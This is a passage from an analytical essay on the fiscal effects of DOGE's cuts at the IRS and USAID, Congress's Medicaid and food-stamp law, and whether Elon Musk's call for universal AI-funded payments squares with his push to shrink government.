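People whose returns an employee had to review had a harder time. About 1.1 million refunds came late, after an average wait of five and a half weeks. Only 19% of calls reached an employee on the phone line for people who must prove their identity because the IRS suspects identity theft. Some of the poor phone service was deliberate. The IRS didn't have enough staff to handle calls, letters and unresolved cases all at once, so it followed Collins's advice to put more employees on the letters and cases.

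The IRS also had to undo some of the cuts. It moved 1,173 employees to taxpayer service against their will, more than half of them from senior grades. It kept paying them their usual salaries, though many were answering phones. NOTUS reports that the agency got special authority in 2026 to hire 8,000 people quickly.

Frank Bisignano, who runs both SSA and the IRS, defends the smaller workforce. He told Congress he had "yet to find one piece of paper" explaining why 100,000 was the right number of employees. That is a reasonable challenge, and the tax season suggests that machines can do much of the routine work, but his argument is less convincing for audits.

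### How much tax revenue did the government lose?

Audits brought in $6.5 billion in fiscal 2025, down from $10 billion the year before, according to Michigan Public's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). Total enforcement revenue, which includes collecting overdue tax, fell from $98.7 billion to $93.8 billion. That drop is slightly more than the government can expect to save in a full year from the IRS departures, and it came while many of the departing employees were still on paid leave.

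The drop looks worse than it was because it is measured against 2024, a record year that followed heavy hiring under Joe Biden. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* reports that enforcement revenue in 2025 was still above its 2023 level, and that the IRS collected a record $5.3 trillion in all. The Treasury says enforcement revenue then rose by 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026, according to AllMind's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*, an automated news summary. But an audit can take years to bring in money, so much of that revenue may come from cases that employees opened before they left.

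The Budget Lab, a research center at Yale, has estimated the long-term loss several times, with very different results. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation describes the early estimates, and The Deep Dive's *DOGE Cuts In IRS, Meant To Increase Savings, Would Actually Boost Budget* (2026) describes the latest.

| Budget Lab estimate | Loss over ten years |
|---|---|
| 22,000 fewer employees (early 2025) | $198 billion |
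| 22,000 fewer employees, and taxpayers become less honest (early 2025) | $1.9 trillion |
| Almost 28,000 fewer employees (2026) | $598 billion |

(The first and last figures subtract the savings on staff.)

The estimates differ so much mainly because nobody knows how people will behave when they think an audit is unlikely. Most tax comes in without any enforcement. If people paid 1% less, the IRS would collect $53 billion less a year, more than half of what its enforcement now brings in. The 2026 estimate implies a loss of about $64 billion a year before savings, so it probably assumes a good deal of extra cheating as well as fewer audits. The results so far neither confirm nor rule out that increase in cheating.

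If the 2026 estimate is right, the lost tax revenue would be more than twice the $30 billion a year that the government could save from all of DOGE's workforce cuts. Even the lowest estimate, about $20 billion a year, would offset about two-thirds of those savings.

Congress is responsible for part of the weaker enforcement. It gave the IRS nearly $80 billion in extra funding in 2022 but has taken back $53 billion since 2023, mostly from enforcement, according to the Tax Policy Center (2026). The extra enforcement money ran out at the end of 2025, so the IRS might have had to let some auditors go even without DOGE. The Budget Lab separately estimates that a recent $20 billion funding cut will add $263 billion to deficits over ten years.

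All this makes it harder to fund checks by taxing the rich. Audits of partnerships, which many wealthy people use to hold their investments, fell by 76% between 2023 and 2025.

### USAID and the estimates of deaths

Musk was most directly involved in closing USAID, the main foreign aid agency. In February 2025 he wrote that he had spent the weekend "feeding USAID into the wood chipper". In March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the administration had canceled 83% of the agency's programs because they did not serve the national interest. USAID stopped operating on July 1, and the State Department took over what remained. Congress had not voted to close the agency, though later that month it rescinded some of the aid money.

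A study in the medical journal The Lancet projected that the USAID cuts could cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. According to the UCLA Fielding School of Public Health, where some of the researchers work, the team first compared death rates in countries and years with more and less USAID funding from 2001 to 2021, adjusting for differences such as income, education and health systems. High funding was associated with 15% fewer deaths. The team then projected what would happen if most of the funding stayed cut.

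The projection ranges from roughly 8 to 20 million, and the real uncertainty is larger. Countries that received a lot from USAID may also have had other donors or more capable governments, so the model could overstate USAID's effect. Other donors might also fill part of the gap, and the US has kept some HIV and other health programs going. However, Michigan Public's *Study* (2025) reports that the largest reductions were in deaths from HIV/AIDS, malaria and neglected tropical diseases. USAID spent heavily on fighting those diseases, so the link between its funding and fewer deaths is probably not a coincidence.

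Some of the same researchers published a second study in February 2026 that covered aid from all rich countries. It projected 9.4 million additional deaths by 2030 if current trends continue, according to CNN, and about 23 million if the cuts become much deeper. *US funding cuts set to drive 23 million excess deaths* (Collins, 2026) attributes the higher figure mainly to the US, but Britain, Germany and Canada have cut aid too. The 9.4 million is lower than the first study's 14 million even though it covers more donors, which shows how much these totals depend on the model.

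Devex (2026) reports that a USAID spokesperson dismissed the second study by attacking The Lancet's record on the origin of COVID-19, a criticism that doesn't address whether the estimate is right. In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, Musk denied that the aid cuts had caused deaths.

The figure of 14 million deaths is a projection, not a count, so it is reasonable to doubt it. Musk's denial is much harder to defend, because the cuts closed HIV clinics in South Africa and ended medical programs in Afghanistan, and some patients would have had nowhere else to go. Even if the first study overstated the deaths tenfold, the cuts would still cause 1.4 million.

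### Medicaid, food stamps and the law Musk opposed

Congress, not DOGE, made the largest cuts to benefits for poor Americans, in a law Trump signed on July 4, 2025, about five weeks after Musk left. The law, which Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill, requires many adults on Medicaid to show that they work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, starting by 2027. It also extends the work rules for food stamps to more people and makes many states pay part of the cost.

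The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law would cut Medicaid spending by more than $900 billion and food stamps by $187 billion over ten years, and leave 10 million more people uninsured by 2034. The Medicaid and food stamp cuts average about $110 billion a year, well over three times the most that DOGE's workforce cuts are likely to save. That would fund payments of only about $400 a year per adult.

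Musk called the law a "disgusting abomination" and told CBS that it would increase the deficit and undermine DOGE's work. These cuts were not why he opposed it. Trump suggested that Musk was really upset about losing tax credits for electric cars. Musk replied that Congress could still end those credits but should remove the wasteful spending.

He was right about the deficit. The budget office expected the law to add $3.4 trillion to it over ten years, because the tax cuts were much larger than the spending cuts. Most of that increase came from making earlier tax cuts permanent, which Senate Republicans' accounting method treated as free, according to another Tax Policy Center (2026) paper.

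### What the pandemic checks required

The pandemic checks are the closest precedent for paying nearly everyone. Congress approved $1,200 per adult in March 2020, up to $600 that December and $1,400 in March 2021. The IRS sent about 476 million payments worth $814 billion, roughly what three months of $12,000-a-year payments to all adults would cost today. The first money reached bank accounts about two weeks after the March 2020 law passed.

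The IRS could move that fast because it already had the income and bank details of most households from their tax returns. For many people who don't file returns, it used Social Security's records. It still missed others, often very poor people, and in September 2020 it wrote to about 9 million who might not have claimed their money. People without bank details on file had to wait for a paper check or a debit card.

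Speed also led to mistakes. GAO found that by the end of April 2020, nearly 1.1 million payments, worth $1.4 billion, had gone to people who had died. A permanent program would need better death records and a way to track births, moves and new bank accounts.

Musk's checks would be simpler in that the IRS would not need to verify anyone's income if everyone got the same amount. But monthly checks to 269 million adults would mean 3.2 billion payments a year, and people who lived on them would need errors fixed quickly. If 1% had a problem in a given month, 2.7 million people would need help. In the 2026 tax season, the IRS's busiest phone line received 3.4 million calls over about three and a half months, and employees answered fewer than a third of them.

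## Does Musk's call for payments contradict his cuts?

Cutting waste and sending people money are compatible aims, and Musk predicted a universal high income more than a year before DOGE existed. He explains the cuts as a way to keep the country solvent until AI makes it rich. That explanation is coherent, but he expects AI to take many jobs before robots produce abundance and hasn't said what people should live on in between. The deeper conflict is that Musk wants government to do as little as possible, yet under his plan most people could come to depend on it.

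### The charge

Musk set out to cut $2 trillion from federal spending, then proposed universal payments. At $36,000 per adult, the payments would add $9.7 trillion a year to federal spending and cost nearly six times as much as Social Security, which Musk had called a Ponzi scheme. They would be by far the largest benefit program in US history. Barrington wrote that the call for checks "sounds like a complete reversal", though he thought the truth was more complicated.

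### The "Ponzi scheme" remark

Musk called Social Security "the biggest Ponzi scheme of all time" on Joe Rogan's podcast on February 28, 2025. He argued that people are living much longer than expected and having fewer babies, according to Latin Times' *Elon Musk Claims Social Security Is 'The Biggest Ponzi Scheme'*.

A Ponzi scheme is a fraud that pays early investors with money from later ones until it runs out of recruits. Social Security resembles one only in that it pays today's retirees mostly from the taxes of today's workers. But it does so openly, nobody running it keeps a share of the money, and Congress can raise taxes or trim benefits if money runs short. For these reasons, the fact-checker Louis Jacobson rated the claim false in *Is Social Security a Ponzi scheme?* (2025).

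Musk was right that Social Security is under strain. In 2024 its trustees projected that the trust funds would be unable to pay full benefits by 2035. But he objects that there are too few workers, and he also expects robots to do the work. In that future the country could easily produce what retirees need. Payroll taxes would raise too little because robots earn no wages, so Congress would have to find the money elsewhere, as it would for a universal high income.

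### "The big one to eliminate"

On March 10, 2025, Musk told Larry Kudlow of Fox Business that most federal spending goes to entitlements, benefits the law guarantees to everyone who qualifies. "So, that's, like, the big one to eliminate", he said, and put the amount at $500 billion to $700 billion a year. Pete Buttigieg, a former transportation secretary, took this as proof that Republicans wanted to cut Social Security, according to Fox Business' *Dems zero in on Musk wanting to cut Social Security, Medicare waste*.

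The context suggests that Musk meant eliminating waste and fraud, not the programs themselves. Shelton's *‘Big one to eliminate’* notes that Kudlow had asked him about waste, fraud and abuse. The Hill's *White House says Trump won’t cut Social Security, Medicare after Musk remarks* includes the start of Musk's answer, "the waste and fraud in entitlement spending", which some shorter quotations omit. The main benefit programs also cost about $4.5 trillion a year at fiscal 2026 rates, so his $700 billion figure can't have referred to all of them. The next day, a reporter asked whether he could guarantee uninterrupted Social Security payments. Musk replied, "We are going to be very careful with any benefits", and said that tackling waste and fraud was the only way to preserve the programs.

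Musk's figure was much too high, though the White House's *FACT CHECK* (2025) called him "exactly right". GAO had estimated that fraud costs the government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. Poynter (2025) points out that this estimate covers every federal program, not just benefits, and relies on data from 2018 to 2022, when pandemic aid attracted record fraud. The White House did not answer a question about where the $600 billion to $700 billion came from. Saving $700 billion would require about 15% of benefit spending to be waste or fraud, more than twice the highest rate GAO estimated for the government as a whole.

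At the other extreme, the White House budget office counted only $4 billion to $7 billion a year in fraud confirmed by courts or similar proceedings. Actual fraud is surely higher, since much of it goes undetected. Medicare and Medicaid made more than $140 billion in improper payments in 2024, but many improper payments are legitimate and just lack the right paperwork. So Musk did not call for cutting anyone's rightful benefits, but he set a target that the government could probably have reached only by cutting them.

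### Musk's case for consistency

Musk gave his fullest explanation in November 2025, after he had left DOGE, when he said on Nikhil Kamath's podcast that AI and robotics were "pretty much the only thing" that would solve the debt crisis. *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’* (Pringle, 2025) reports that Musk expected deflation to push interest rates to zero, making the debt a smaller problem.

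The next month he looked back on DOGE with the podcaster Katie Miller, in what *Elon Musk admits DOGE was only ‘somewhat successful’* (Barrow, 2025) calls a "friendly interview with his aide". He first called DOGE "a little bit successful", then "somewhat successful", according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *Doge, AI, Mars, and the Future of Humanity* (2025). He was proudest of a change to the Treasury's computers, which now require a code and an explanation for each payment. He said this stopped as much as $200 billion a year in improper payments, but offered no evidence.

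Musk said he would not do DOGE again. He said he would have worked on his companies instead, and people would not have burned Tesla cars in protest. He regretted DOGE's consequences for him but not the attempt to shrink government, and he still wanted "the least amount done by government possible".

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Musk what the point of the DOGE cuts was if AI would soon make the economy grow so fast. Musk answered that waste and fraud are bad in any case. He also said he had hoped to "slow down the bankruptcy of the United States" and give AI and robots enough time to solve the debt. Without them, he said, the country was "1000% going to go bankrupt". By December 2026 he was warning that only "superintelligence robots" could prevent a "total societal collapse" (Welch, 2026, *Elon Musk Claims Only 'Superintelligence Robots' Can Prevent 'Total Societal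 Collapse'*).

On this view, it is consistent to cut spending while resources are scarce and make payments once they are plentiful. Musk's record gives this some support. He was already predicting a universal high income in 2023 and 2024, so he did not replace one belief with another. He also opposed Trump's 2025 tax and spending law because it would increase the deficit. But he gave the explanation about buying time more than eight months after leaving DOGE, so it may partly be hindsight.

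A person can also want both fewer federal employees and large federal checks, because cash takes fewer people to administer than most other forms of help. The legal scholar Ava Liu, in *Beyond Redistribution*, traces much of today's thinking on basic income to Milton Friedman, who developed the negative income tax in the 1940s as an alternative to paternalistic welfare programs. Friedman was one of the best-known advocates of small government.

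### Did the cuts buy time?

DOGE did little to reduce government borrowing. The government borrowed about $5.5 billion a day in fiscal 2026, so DOGE's claimed savings of $215 billion, even if all of them were real, would cover 39 days. The workforce cuts would save at most another five or six days of borrowing each year, and lost tax revenue could cancel that out. Krugman thinks DOGE made the deficit slightly worse. Musk failed, but that doesn't make him inconsistent, because the $2 trillion a year he aimed to cut would have roughly balanced the budget.

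It is less clear that the country needed the time. In November 2025 Musk guessed that output would start to outgrow the money supply within three years. The US was very unlikely to go bankrupt by then, with or without DOGE, because it borrows in its own currency. If abundance takes decades, the debt is a much more serious problem, but the government also can't count on abundance to fund the checks any time soon. Cutting waste still makes sense in case AI arrives late, but it was less urgent than Musk claimed.

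Patel also asked why Musk hadn't tried to remove obstacles to growth, such as tariffs on components and slow construction permits. If growth is the only cure for the debt, speeding it up should have been the priority. Musk replied, "I'm not the president", but he wasn't the president when he set out to cut contracts and staff either. He had also told Patel that cutting even obvious waste proved extremely difficult.

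Musk also relies on the same growth both to pay off the debt and to fund the checks. Suppose the economy doubles after inflation, federal revenue doubles with it to $10.8 trillion, and existing spending stays at $7.4 trillion. The government would have $3.4 trillion a year to spare. It could use that to give every adult $12,000 a year, or spend about ten years paying off the $32.3 trillion it owes outside lenders, but not both. If the checks were $36,000 a year, the economy would have to more than triple before any money was left for the debt.

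Zero interest rates would help, because the government now spends over $1.1 trillion a year on interest, about a third of the cost of $12,000 checks. But the government would save that money only gradually, as old bonds matured. Paying for the checks with newly created money would not add to the debt, provided output grew fast enough to prevent inflation.

### The years between

Musk's reasoning covers the present and a distant future, but AI could take many jobs before output has grown very much.

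| | AI has taken few jobs | AI has taken many jobs |
|---|---|---|
| **Output has grown little** | Musk favors cutting waste | People need money, but someone has to give up income to provide it |
| **Output has grown enormously** | Lower prices help most people, and checks matter less | Musk's checks could work without causing inflation |

Musk's own forecast makes the top right corner likely. He told The Economist in July that AI would "very quickly" do any digital job better than a person, and that it already wrote software better than at least 90% of professionals. Automating physical work also requires robots, so programmers and accountants could lose their pay years before robots make housing or food much cheaper. The economists in the Chicago Fed survey expected a milder version of this if AI progress was rapid, with millions of jobs lost and only moderately faster growth.

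Economists also doubt that automation will spread as fast as Musk expects, according to Fortune (2026). A slower pace would give people more time to retrain but would also delay the abundance that is supposed to fund the checks.

Musk has conceded that the transition will be "a bumpy road". When Beddoes asked what governments should do about the risks now, he talked about AI companies testing each other's models for dangers. He did not mention unemployment insurance, retraining or a smaller initial payment.

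He has not backed a new tax either. In the interview, Beddoes raised redistribution, and Musk answered that the Treasury should issue checks. When she asked whether he should pay more tax to fund transfer programs, he disagreed, though he said he was fine with eventually paying trillions. The Economist still wrote afterward that Musk suggests large-scale redistribution may be needed.

Others have proposed measures for these years. Jason Stockwood, Britain's investment minister, told the Financial Times that his government was considering a basic income for workers in places where AI threatens many jobs, to ease the decline of affected industries. Bores's plan for payments that start automatically would also fit Musk's reasoning well, and Musk could support it without contradicting anything he has said about waste or debt.

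### Would abundance reach people without a law?

Some of the gains would reach people without a law to distribute them. When companies compete, lower costs usually lead to lower prices, and cheap phones have reached billions of people this way. Musk takes this much further, asking Beddoes what anyone would need money for if robots produced more than people could consume.

That depends on who owns the robots and on what terms the owners share the output. Beddoes asked Musk whether his companies would sell robots or use them to make goods and services. He replied that it would be vanity to think he could control an AI vastly smarter than himself. That may be true in the long run, but until then the owners will decide whom the robots serve and at what price.

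A rich country can spend heavily on health care and still leave people out. Americans spent $14,775 each on it in 2024, almost twice the average in comparable countries, yet about 26.7 million went all of 2025 without health insurance. Stanciuc cites these figures alongside Musk's promise that everyone will get better medical care than he does. Robots could make treatment much cheaper, and cost is the main reason people go without it, but people with no income couldn't pay even a low price.

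Suppose AI cut the cost of living by 90%, so that a person who now needs $3,000 a month could live just as well on $300. Someone who had lost all their income would still need that $300. Paying it to every adult every month would cost about $970 billion a year, less than the government now spends on interest. A universal income would then be easy to afford, but Congress would still have to pass it.

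In his April post, Musk asked the federal government to issue checks, which implies that AI would not spread its benefits by itself.

### Small government and universal checks

Musk's explanation doesn't resolve the conflict between his call for payments and his distrust of government power. He told Patel that government is "simply the biggest and worst corporation" and that it may be the biggest danger if AI goes wrong, because it could use AI to suppress the population. A government that supplied most people's income could threaten to take it away. He could answer that the law should give everyone the same payment and leave officials no discretion over who gets it. That would reduce the danger, but a later Congress could change the law.

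Musk also thinks the government is very bad at preventing waste. He told Patel that calling it 90% efficient would be generous, which would mean at least $750 billion a year of waste and fraud. Patel called this a strange way to estimate fraud, since it starts from a guess. By the same reasoning, though, $9.7 trillion of checks would lose $970 billion a year. Even at the 1% fraud rate that Musk says PayPal struggled to reach, the losses would come to $97 billion. The real losses might well be smaller, because a payment to everyone has no income test to cheat. The government would mainly need to know who exists and who is alive, but Musk complains that its records of this are poor.

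He also found that government payments are very hard to stop, because the people who receive them complain and tell sympathetic stories. He was talking about fraudsters, but honest recipients complain too. If inflation rose or output fell short of his forecast, Congress would have to reduce a payment that every voter received, which by his own account of Washington it probably couldn't do.

Immigration is another problem for his position. In the Kudlow interview, Musk said without offering proof that Democrats used Social Security to attract and keep illegal immigrants, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump will ‘protect’ entitlements despite Musk’s elimination talk*. Immigrants without legal status generally can't collect Social Security. He has since told Miller and The Economist that generous benefits draw people from poorer countries. A $36,000 check would be a stronger attraction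 than almost any existing benefit. Limiting the checks to citizens would weaken that attraction, but Musk hasn't said whether he would do so.

### Disputes about motive

Progressives in Congress are divided over Musk's support. Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman, a New Jersey Democrat who has introduced a bill for a basic income trial, told Semafor that the technology billionaires must have some love "deep down in the recesses of their hearts", but said of their support, "I don't think it's out of charity. It's out of business." Ocasio-Cortez questioned whether the billionaires would pay the necessary taxes, and Santens called Musk's support a marketing tactic.

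By contrast, Representative Ilhan Omar of Minnesota, who has sponsored a similar bill, said "Welcome on board" and added that it was important for people like Musk and Altman to join the effort. Yet Musk had attacked her in the Miller interview as an example of how immigrants vote.

Brian Hamilton, who founded a financial technology company, describes a more specific business motive. In *Musk’s ‘universal high income’ serves tech oligarchs more than workers* (2026), he argues that payments would reduce resistance to rapid automation, which benefits the companies that build and use AI. Taxpayers would bear the cost. He thinks people whose technology destroys jobs should pay the workers "from your own pocket, not my pocket".

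Whether Hamilton is right depends on how the government raises the money. Suppose a company replaces 1,000 people who earn $80,000 each and saves $80 million a year. If the government sends each of them $36,000 and funds it with a general sales tax, shoppers pay $36 million and the company keeps its whole saving. If the government taxes the company $36 million instead, the company still saves $44 million and nobody else pays. Hamilton's objection is therefore a good one against Musk's proposal, which doesn't say who would pay, but not against checks in general.

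It also isn't necessarily bad if payments make people less hostile to automation, since people who get fair compensation for a loss have less reason to fight it. It would be bad if people stopped resisting because they were promised future checks, then lost their jobs and never got the checks. A law guaranteeing the payments, passed before the layoffs, would prevent that.

Liu's broader concern is that a basic income would compensate workers but leave technology companies in charge of what to automate. She gives the example of self-checkout, which stores adopted to save on labor by shifting the work to customers. Musk presents automation as unstoppable, and told Miller he would slow AI and robotics down if he could. Liu accepts that a basic income could reduce inequality and help people who had lost their jobs, but she thinks unions and employee ownership should also give workers a say in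 what gets automated.

The Economist writes that Musk's optimism about AI "conveniently serves his own interests". It probably does, but people often believe things that also benefit them. The SpaceX shares he has promised to children count somewhat in his favor, since he bears most of the cost.

Whatever Musk's reasons, his influence could help supporters of cash payments. In *Elon Musk Has a Point on the AI Economy*, Smith (2026) describes how Michael Tubbs, then a mayor in California, gave more than 100 low-income residents unconditional cash for two years. Cities in 35 states followed, until Republicans tried to ban such programs. Musk spent hundreds of millions of dollars to help elect a Republican president, so he may be better able than Tubbs or Omar to persuade Republicans. As of September 2026, though, he had not proposed a bill.
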